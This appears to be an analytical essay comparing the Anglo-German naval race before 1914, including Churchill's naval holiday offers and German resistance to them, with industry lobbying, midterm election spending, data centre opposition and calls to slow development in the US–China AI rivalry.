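Churchill made his first offer on 18 March 1912, when he presented his first naval estimates. He began with a threat, recorded in Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1912-13* (1912). Britain would keep at least 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany would have under its existing Naval Law, and would begin two ships for every one Germany added. The table adds up his figures for the next six years.

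| German programme | German ships begun | British ships begun | British lead in new ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | 12 | 21 | 9 |
| Two ships added | 14 | 25 | 11 |
| Three ships added | 15 | 27 | 12 |

On these terms, every battleship that Germany added would leave it further behind. But Churchill promised that Britain would also build less if Germany did, without a signed agreement. He expected Germany to begin three capital ships in 1913 and Britain five. If Germany began none, Britain would begin none either, and Germany would save between £6 million and £7 million.

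On 26 March 1913 Churchill suggested that all the naval powers stop beginning capital ships for twelve months, and said this would not alter their relative strength (Hansard's *Mr. Churchill's Statement*). By his own reasoning that was not quite true. He had told the Commons the year before that the strength of navies at war should be measured by subtracting one fleet from the other, and cancelling five British ships and three German ones would have cut Britain's lead by two. But Britain had far more of the older battleships, and he had also said that each new German ship made them lose value faster. A pause would have kept them useful for longer, so the Germans had some reason to suspect that the proposal favoured Britain.

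Churchill made his third and most precise offer at Manchester on 18 October 1913. The Spectator (1913) reported that Britain would postpone four ships for twelve months if Germany postponed two. Britain would save £12 million over three years and Germany £6 million. Churchill assumed that the other great powers would join in. His four ships did not include those expected from Canada or any that Britain might need in the Mediterranean, so a suspicious German could expect Britain to keep building some ships during the holiday.

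### The German replies

Germany never officially answered Churchill's first offer. The Kaiser sent him a courteous message that such an arrangement was possible only between allies, and privately called the speech arrogant. In 1913 Bethmann Hollweg told the Reichstag that he had received no formal proposals. Maurer finds that his government, meanwhile, had its ambassador tell Sir Edward Grey that it did not want the idea mentioned in public again. In August 1913 a British MP pointed out that *Nauticus*, the yearbook of Tirpitz's ministry, had also raised difficulties (Hansard (1913)).

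In February 1914 Tirpitz told the Reichstag's budget committee that a "holiday year" was impossible. The Spectator (1914) reported that he promised to examine any positive proposals with goodwill, but Maurer, drawing on British diplomatic papers, reports that he said Germany would reject even a formal offer. In the same speech he accepted a ratio of sixteen British dreadnoughts to ten German ones. This was a small concession, because he had long aimed at two German battleships for every three British, or ten to fifteen. The ratio was compatible with the Naval Law, but a holiday would have required Germany to depart from it for a year.

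Epkenhans, in his study of the shipyards, concludes that the deciding factor was Tirpitz's fear that a naval holiday, a year's pause in shipbuilding, would undermine the Naval Law. The law spared him from making a fresh case for every battleship. If the Reichstag skipped a year without harm, deputies might want to skip another.

Tirpitz had good reason to worry about the Reichstag deputies. The Social Democrats were now the largest party, and a big increase in the army was about to raise taxes. In the late spring of 1913 he complained that these demands, together with the general wish for an understanding with England, would "pave the way for Churchill's plans". He thought the Reichstag was less opposed to a naval holiday than before. The press was much more hostile. After Churchill's Manchester speech, the British ambassador reported almost universal disapproval in the important German newspapers,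 and Count Reventlow suggested that Churchill take a holiday from making speeches.

Popular navalism is a poor explanation for the refusal. Tirpitz could rely on the newspapers, but he feared that elected politicians might find the offer attractive.

### The shipyards and the three-year battleship

Employment was a lesser reason for refusing, though Epkenhans does not think it trivial. Some German newspapers raised it at once. According to a cable from Berlin in the Auckland Star's *Holiday Proposal* (1913), they claimed that Churchill wanted to let shipyards catch up on their arrears, and that German yards short of work would have to close.

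They were right about the arrears. Two days before the cable, Churchill had told the Commons that he had asked for less money than the programme would nominally cost, because British shipyards were too congested for contractors to do the work in time (Hansard). A year without new orders would have been much easier for those yards than for German ones. However, German yards were less short of work than before. In 1913 they delivered about 459,000 tons of merchant shipping, three times as much as in 1898, although the yards that built warships were still in financial trouble.

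Tirpitz also kept to building times of about three years, compared with two in Britain, partly to spread work among all the yards. The number of ships under construction at any time is roughly the number begun each year multiplied by the years each one takes. After the 1912 amendment, Germany was due to begin an average of two and a half ships a year. At three years each, that kept seven or eight ships under construction. At two years each, it would have kept only five for the six private yards and the imperial dockyards to share.

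With faster construction, the yards would have had the same total work, but they would have finished each ship sooner and waited longer for the next. A one-year holiday would have had a similar effect, removing about a third of the ships under construction for as long as the gap lasted.

Epkenhans calls some of the military consequences grotesque. A navy that wanted to challenge Britain accepted slow construction partly to keep its suppliers in business. The yards' weakness slowed the race, but it also gave the ministry another reason not to stop.

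### Opponents of a pause in Britain

Churchill's British critics were mainly politicians, journalists and diplomats. Arthur Lee saw "almost insuperable obstacles" to a naval holiday. Another Conservative MP, Eyres-Monsell, called the proposal undignified and wanted Britain to show its determination by borrowing for the navy if necessary (Hansard (1913)). Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior Foreign Office official, thought it dangerous to negotiate with an unscrupulous adversary. Maurer names no arms firm among the opponents, but he relies mostly on political and diplomatic papers, which might not record a firm's lobbying. Firms with full order books also had little need to object.

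Historians disagree about whether Churchill meant the offer seriously. Bönker says that talk of naval holidays served a "strictly propagandistic purpose", while Maurer sees a persistent attempt to end the race. A German refusal was useful to Churchill because he needed the votes of Liberals who hated paying for battleships, and a refusal helped show them that the government had tried. In May 1914 he told Asquith and Grey that he did not expect an agreement, and he cited the "very strong feeling" about naval expenditure as a reason to let him raise the subject with Tirpitz.

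Yet Churchill had also prepared other proposals for that meeting, which he hoped to hold during the Kiel regatta. He wanted to limit the size of capital ships, station fewer of them in home waters and allow mutual inspections to reduce spying. He would hardly have needed these proposals if he had been interested only in appearances. Maurer seems right that Churchill would have welcomed a pause, even if he also valued the offer as a way to get his estimates passed.

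Grey stopped the visit, partly because he did not want Churchill running foreign policy, and Asquith backed him. Ballin, a shipowner, and Cassel, a banker, had again been the go-betweens, so the businessmen who intervened most directly in these negotiations were trying to bring about an agreement.

### When governments resisted the pressure for ships

British ministers had already shown that they could build less. The Liberals began three capital ships in the 1906 programme and three in 1907, although the Admiralty had said in 1905 that it needed four a year. Private firms lost orders for guns and munitions. The Conservatives protested, the junior Sea Lords wrote their memorandum, and the rebels left the Navy League to campaign on their own, but the 1908 estimates still included only two dreadnoughts.

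The cuts lasted only while Britain's lead looked safe. Germany meanwhile enlarged its programme through the naval law amendments of 1906 and 1908, and Britain then made up the shortfall with the eight ships of 1909. A British government could slow its shipbuilding on its own, but it could not keep doing so if Germany continued to build.

In Germany the main limit was money. The naval budget rose from 259 million marks in 1906 to 419 million in 1909, and Bülow began to doubt that the country could afford both a strong army and a strong navy. The dispute over new taxes in 1908 and 1909 showed how unwilling the Conservatives were to pay. Even when the shipyards pleaded for work in 1910, Tirpitz ruled out extra battleships, partly for lack of money.

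Weir notes that the Reichstag's spending priorities shifted back to the army in 1912. Adolf Wermuth, the head of the Treasury, resigned that year rather than accept more naval spending, and his successor, Hermann Kühn, resisted it just as firmly. Seligmann (2024), in *Britannia Victorious?*, describes reports from the British naval attaché in Berlin that Tirpitz and the "Large Navy Party" were losing influence. The attaché thought Britain's determination to stay ahead had discredited them. That determination probably helped limit German naval spending, but the cost of the army would have made a larger fleet difficult to afford anyway.

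The League kept campaigning, but in the spring of 1914 its support, along with that of the ministry and the Kaiser, was not enough to win more money for the navy. In February Tirpitz had told the Reichstag that Germany needed more ships to show the flag abroad. The Spectator (1914) remarked that he had practically adopted the League's demands, after having to retreat from them in 1912. That spring he asked for an extra 150 to 200 million marks for the navy, and the Kaiser wanted more warships. Bethmann Hollweg fended them off on diplomatic and financial grounds. Maurer thinks Tirpitz and the Kaiser were only waiting for a better opportunity, but the war came too soon to show whether they would have found one.

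### The British estimates of 1914

The strongest British challenge to naval spending came from inside the Cabinet. David Lloyd George, who called the arms competition "organised insanity", pressed Churchill for reductions during the winter of 1913–14, and many Liberals supported him. In February 1914, speakers at a meeting in the Queen's Hall in London also argued for cuts.

Churchill's position weakened when the Canadian prime minister said he could no longer promise three dreadnoughts. Asquith eventually advised him to "throw a baby or two out of the sledge". Churchill thought he had already cut as much as he could, and he got most of what he wanted, according to the International Churchill Society (2015). On 17 March 1914 he presented what he called the largest naval estimates the Commons had ever seen, including four new battleships.

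The arms firms gained from this outcome, but new battleships were not the main reason the estimates had grown. The Spectator (1914) reported Churchill's figures, according to which spending on everything except new construction had risen by £6.75 million over the past three years. Pay and food accounted for more than £2 million of this, an oil reserve for £1.5 million and the new air service for nearly £1 million.

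He had made a similar point in 1913, when he measured dreadnought construction by multiplying the number of ships by the months of work on each. The total fell from 146 in 1912–13 to 134 in 1913–14, but the naval estimates rose to £46.3 million. The holiday he proposed at Manchester would have saved Britain an average of £4 million a year for three years, less than a tenth of those estimates.

Churchill had publicly promised to reduce British building if Germany reduced its own, and this rule probably helped him against Lloyd George. In February 1914 he told the Commons that Germany had instead enlarged its programme since he made the promise (Hansard (1914)). Lloyd George could attack the cost, but cutting the battleships would have meant abandoning a standard that the government had announced and that the opposition could easily check.

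### Starting, speeding up and leaving the race

There is little evidence that leagues or firms started the race. Tirpitz had decided on 19 battleships before industrialists met to campaign for them and before the German Navy League existed.

The evidence that domestic interests helped speed up the race is stronger than the evidence that they prevented it from being stopped. Tirpitz (1920), in *England and the German Fleet*, recalled that in 1905–06 the Kaiser, heavily influenced by a Navy League campaign, wanted him to shorten the service life of large ships. Tirpitz refused then, but in 1908 he shortened the life of battleships, which raised the building tempo to four a year. He was writing after Germany had lost the war, and had good reason to portray himself as more moderate than the people around him. Still, his account suggests that the League could influence the Kaiser and that its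 agitation may have helped bring about the faster tempo. The change also suited Tirpitz's long-standing wish to build a steady three ships a year, so he might have made it without the League's pressure.

The evidence best supports the view that domestic interests made the race hard to leave, though some mattered more than others. Bönker gives considerable weight to industry and the press, because any large cut would have harmed particular firms and offended a public that saw a great navy as part of national strength. In Germany, the Naval Office's attachment to the Naval Law mattered more. Even if German yards had been as busy as British ones in 1913, Tirpitz would have refused a pause in shipbuilding because he wanted to protect the law. Without it, the chancellor, the Treasury and the largest party in the Reichstag could have tried each year to drop a battleship. The shipyards would have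 complained, but British firms complained after 1906 and still lost their orders.

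## Do industry, prestige and public opinion sustain an AI race in the same way?

British gunmakers complained when the Liberals cut the naval programme after 1906, but they could not start a battleship without an order. Companies that develop artificial intelligence can start a new model whenever they have the money, most of which comes from customers and private investors. Even so, American companies and politicians have often described AI as a race with China since 2017. In the strongest version, the goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match or beat people at most intellectual tasks.

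Writers on AI mention the naval race, but mostly in passing. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) cites the dreadnought as a classic case of a technology that affected relations between states. Two papers on limiting advanced AI draw on the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, but they are about diplomacy rather than lobbyists or voters. The parallels with Krupp, Mulliner and the navy leagues therefore have to come from comparing the evidence directly, which makes them more tentative.

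### Is China racing?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race carried risks separate from those of an actual race. Thilo Hagendorff, who reported their argument in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), thought competition made safety precautions and cooperation less likely, whether the race was "a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a 2025 passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), arguing that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He found the stronger forms of the race narrative almost exclusively in the West, where many of its promoters stood to gain from investment or looser regulation. The race to AGI that did exist, he wrote, was mainly between American companies.

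China's published plans support him. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on a later paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and several colleagues, notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's fullest statement of its AI strategy, does not mention AGI. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" towards it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close. The government mainly wants AI to help the economy move away from cheap exports.

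The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI, but Transformer argues that they invest far less than American firms. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. The comparison leaves out what a company like Alibaba can spend from its other businesses, and a secret state programme would not appear in a published plan. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also doubt that China is racing, but limit the claim to what China says and does in public.

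In 1909 the Admiralty had accurate information about the early German orders but drew the wrong conclusion from it, and claims about China can likewise be separated into facts and the conclusions drawn from them. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* credits Chinese laboratories with genuine innovations and says that copying American models does not fully explain their progress. But it is doubtful whether these facts show that the Chinese government is determined to reach AGI first.

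### Who supplies the warnings?

Much of the lobbying about China comes from the technology industry. Rendall and colleagues compare it with past cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest exaggerated foreign threats, though they think some of today's lobbyists believe what they say. The examples in the table, all from Transformer, show what several companies and one investor have argued, and what they wanted or received.

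| Source of the claim | What it said | What it wanted or received |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | In 2017 he told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding, which he said OpenAI needed |
| Alexandr Wang, Scale AI | China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States | A $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022 |
| Alex Karp, Palantir | Either America owns AI or China and Russia do | Up to $10 billion in Pentagon contracts |
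| American Edge Project, which Meta funds | A patchwork of state laws would let China "surge ahead" | Fewer state rules |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | China could overtake America economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first | Tighter controls on chip exports |
| Nvidia, which makes AI chips | America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world" | Looser controls on chip exports |
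| Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI | The survival of the free world is at stake | A hedge fund, now with over $1.5 billion, that invests in chips, energy and data centres |

The Pentagon had its own reasons to buy AI, so the contracts do not prove that the warnings worked. At least one official was unconvinced by Altman and later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic. The article names both organisations among the people and institutions that shaped American policy towards China, so the link does not seem to have protected them.

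The warnings do reach legislators. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the US Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses often invoked hostility between nations and linked unrestricted AI development to American values, and some senators then took up that link. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the race story has become a political tool against regulation at home and serious agreements abroad. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to beat China through innovation and not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Cruz may have thought this before any company told him so, and hearings seldom show who persuaded whom.

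AI companies also want different things from the rivalry. Vickers and the Coventry Ordnance Works competed for orders, but both gained from a larger naval programme. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips out of China, while Nvidia wants to sell them there, and each presents its policy as the way to win. The US government has repeatedly loosened its export controls and now allows Nvidia's H200 chips into China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. A chip company's interest in foreign sales can evidently weaken a government's efforts to compete as well as strengthen them.

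### Lobbying without an order book

Tirpitz, as the only buyer, could slow the German shipyards by ordering less. Palantir and Scale AI, with their large Pentagon contracts, are in something like Krupp's position. The main AI developers, by contrast, sell to businesses, consumers and many governments, and compete with each other for all of them. That competition would continue even if Americans stopped fearing China, and an American president could not end it just by buying less AI.

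AI developers mostly need permission and help from government. In its comments on President Trump's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, according to Transformer, and used the rivalry to argue for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the merging of economic and security goals "a critical asset for US AI firms", because it wins them patronage from their own government and perhaps from others.

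Influence of this kind is hard to detect. In the naval race, the best evidence would be a ship that the admirals had not asked for. In AI, the equivalent is often a bill that does not become law. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but that does not show that the argument about China was the reason.

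### Money in the 2026 midterms

The industry's most visible effort was in the American congressional elections of November 2026. It worked through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates.

Two rival super PAC networks disagree over how to regulate AI. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that would override state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were among the other largest donors. Stan had explained in July, in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, that the network meant to punish politicians who pushed for state rules. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing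 from Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave it $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a related nonprofit, on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. By far the most expensive was a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where one of the candidates was Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an obvious ally from Bores's defeat.

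After that the committees became cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most they spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

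High success rates can hide results like these. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry's main network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite or likely to win, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats. Such spending changes few results, although it may buy goodwill from people who would have been elected to Congress anyway.

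These networks differ from the navy leagues because a super PAC has donors rather than members and branches. The AI industry also funded both sides of the argument about regulation, whereas no naval contractor seems to have funded a campaign for fewer ships.

### Data centres and a worried public

American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres to train and run their AI models. Like the German shipyards, they are expanding because they expect demand to grow, and an owner whose facilities sit idle has a strong reason to oppose a pause. But a shipyard needed its workers for every new ship, so local officials begged Berlin for orders, whereas much of the work on a data centre ends once it is built.

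In 2026 local pressure was mostly against building data centres. On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures about them. They chose restrictions or bans in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Several Ohio towns banned centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and others banned them altogether. Data centres can bring jobs, investment and property tax, but voters worried about water, noise and land. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, also mentions electricity bills and local control.

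The 40 results are not a fair sample of the country, because the places that held these votes were probably those where people were already angry. Some of the measures in Illinois were also only advisory. A university poll in October found that 71 per cent of Ohioans wanted a temporary ban on new data centres, which suggests that opposition in that state was not confined to a few towns.

State governments have helped pay for the data centre boom. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that the cost of Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres is approaching a projected $3.3 billion. James Talarico promised to end the exemption and won a Senate seat. Chow (2026) concludes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped the Democrats win Congress. The effect of that anger is as hard to separate from voters'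 other concerns as the effect of the navy was in the British election of January 1910.

National opinion was also uneasy, and in October 2026 the polling organisation AP-NORC published a survey titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Navy leagues could build on a liking for the fleet that extended beyond their members. AI companies have no such affection to draw on, although more than a billion people use their products. Public feeling made it risky for British ministers before 1914 to cut the navy too far, whereas in the United States in 2026 it was becoming risky for politicians to look too fond of the AI industry.

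Even so, the public might not support slowing down in every circumstance. The crowds of 1909 were frightened of Germany as well as proud of the navy. Someone can think AI is developing too fast and still want America to stay ahead of China, and a sudden Chinese success might strengthen that desire.

### Prestige without battleships

Political leaders talk about AI much as their predecessors talked about fleets. Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 opens by announcing a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The investor David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. European leaders speak more of sovereignty. According to the news agency Xinhua, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in Dublin in November 2026 that Europe needed at least €500 billion for technological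 sovereignty. Depending less on other countries is a more modest aim than dominance, but it can also justify building at home what a country could buy abroad.

Graham Webster, a researcher at Stanford, told Transformer that Americans treat AGI as a "heroic narrative" in which one laboratory reaches the frontier first. He did not see that kind of story in most Chinese discussion. If he is right, the prestige of winning matters mainly to Americans, whereas the prestige of battleships mattered in both Britain and Germany.

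AI is also much harder to count and display than a fleet. Rendall and colleagues note that it "escapes easy counting" and that measures of its capabilities are often unreliable. An anxious government therefore has no obvious point at which to tell voters that its lead is safe, and a company can cite whichever measure makes its country seem to be falling behind.

The same difficulty affects agreements. The treaty of 1922 limited the size of ships and the width of their gun barrels. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) finds it relevant because these limits also covered ships not yet designed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that the treaty even named the ships to scrap. For AI, it proposes limiting the number of calculations used to train a model, which is fairly easy to measure. But it admits that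 nobody can confidently predict what a new model will do before training it. Rendall and colleagues also expect better algorithms to eventually make powerful AI possible on ordinary hardware, so a fixed limit would gradually become less effective.

### Companies that ask to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei, whose company had long warned about China, wrote in an essay that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve. He wanted outside evaluators inside the leading companies, common safety standards among democracies and, as far as possible, coordination with authoritarian governments. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk were among those who backed his call. The historian Niall Ferguson, who quotes the essay in *AIpocalypse Now* (2026), called the sudden enthusiasm for slowing down a "nonrational decision" and considered the near-universal agreement a bad sign.

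In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes laws that would require the most advanced developers to assess risks and accept outside testing, and would let the government block dangerous training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December (*AI leaders beg*) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning a company was using regulation to serve its own interests.

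Sacks's reading is plausible. Large companies can afford lawyers and safety tests more easily than new ones, and rules that slow everyone down help the leading company stay ahead. Yet the proposed rules would apply first to the most advanced developers, including Anthropic. A company that fears both the technology and its competitors has good reason to ask for a law, since it would lose customers if it slowed down alone. Sacks also has a financial interest in the matter. According to Transformer, his investments include Palantir, Meta, Amazon and Musk's company xAI.

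Churchill's proposal for a naval holiday raised the same suspicion, since a pause would also have favoured Britain. He could have wanted both the pause and the advantage, and so could Amodei. But Churchill was a minister, and the businessmen who worked for an agreement with Germany did not make guns or armour. Heads of supplying firms rarely ask for limits on what they supply, even if their motives for doing so are mixed.

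### The case that the rivalry is real

None of this proves that companies invented the competition with China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that AI will be integral to national power and compares it with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which also have both civilian and military uses. Wang was then running Scale AI, which had Pentagon contracts, but his interest does not make the argument wrong. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, claims that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would give a decisive military and economic advantage. If there is even a modest chance of that, a government would want to stay ahead whether or not companies lobbied it.

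Such a government might also care more about what China could do than about its published intentions, as the Foreign Office clerk Gerald Spicer argued about Germany in 1910. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that some rivalry in AI is inevitable for now. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* also says the competition is real but the American account of it is incomplete. Its author spent 35 years helping American companies do business in China, so he has his own reasons to prefer a calmer view.

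*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars tend not to call the whole AI competition an arms race, because AI is a general technology and not a weapon, though they accept that the competition could include an arms race in military AI. This distinction matters for judging the companies' arguments, because a warning about Chinese drones may be sound but is a poor reason to exempt a chatbot from state law.

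The rivalry can also grow without lobbying. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology restrictions lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan, and each side's response alarms the other. Britain and Germany responded to each other's naval programmes in much the same way.

Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could push China into a race it has not yet joined. If Beijing did start a large state programme for AGI, the companies would say they had been right, and it would be very difficult to tell whether they had predicted the programme or helped to cause it.
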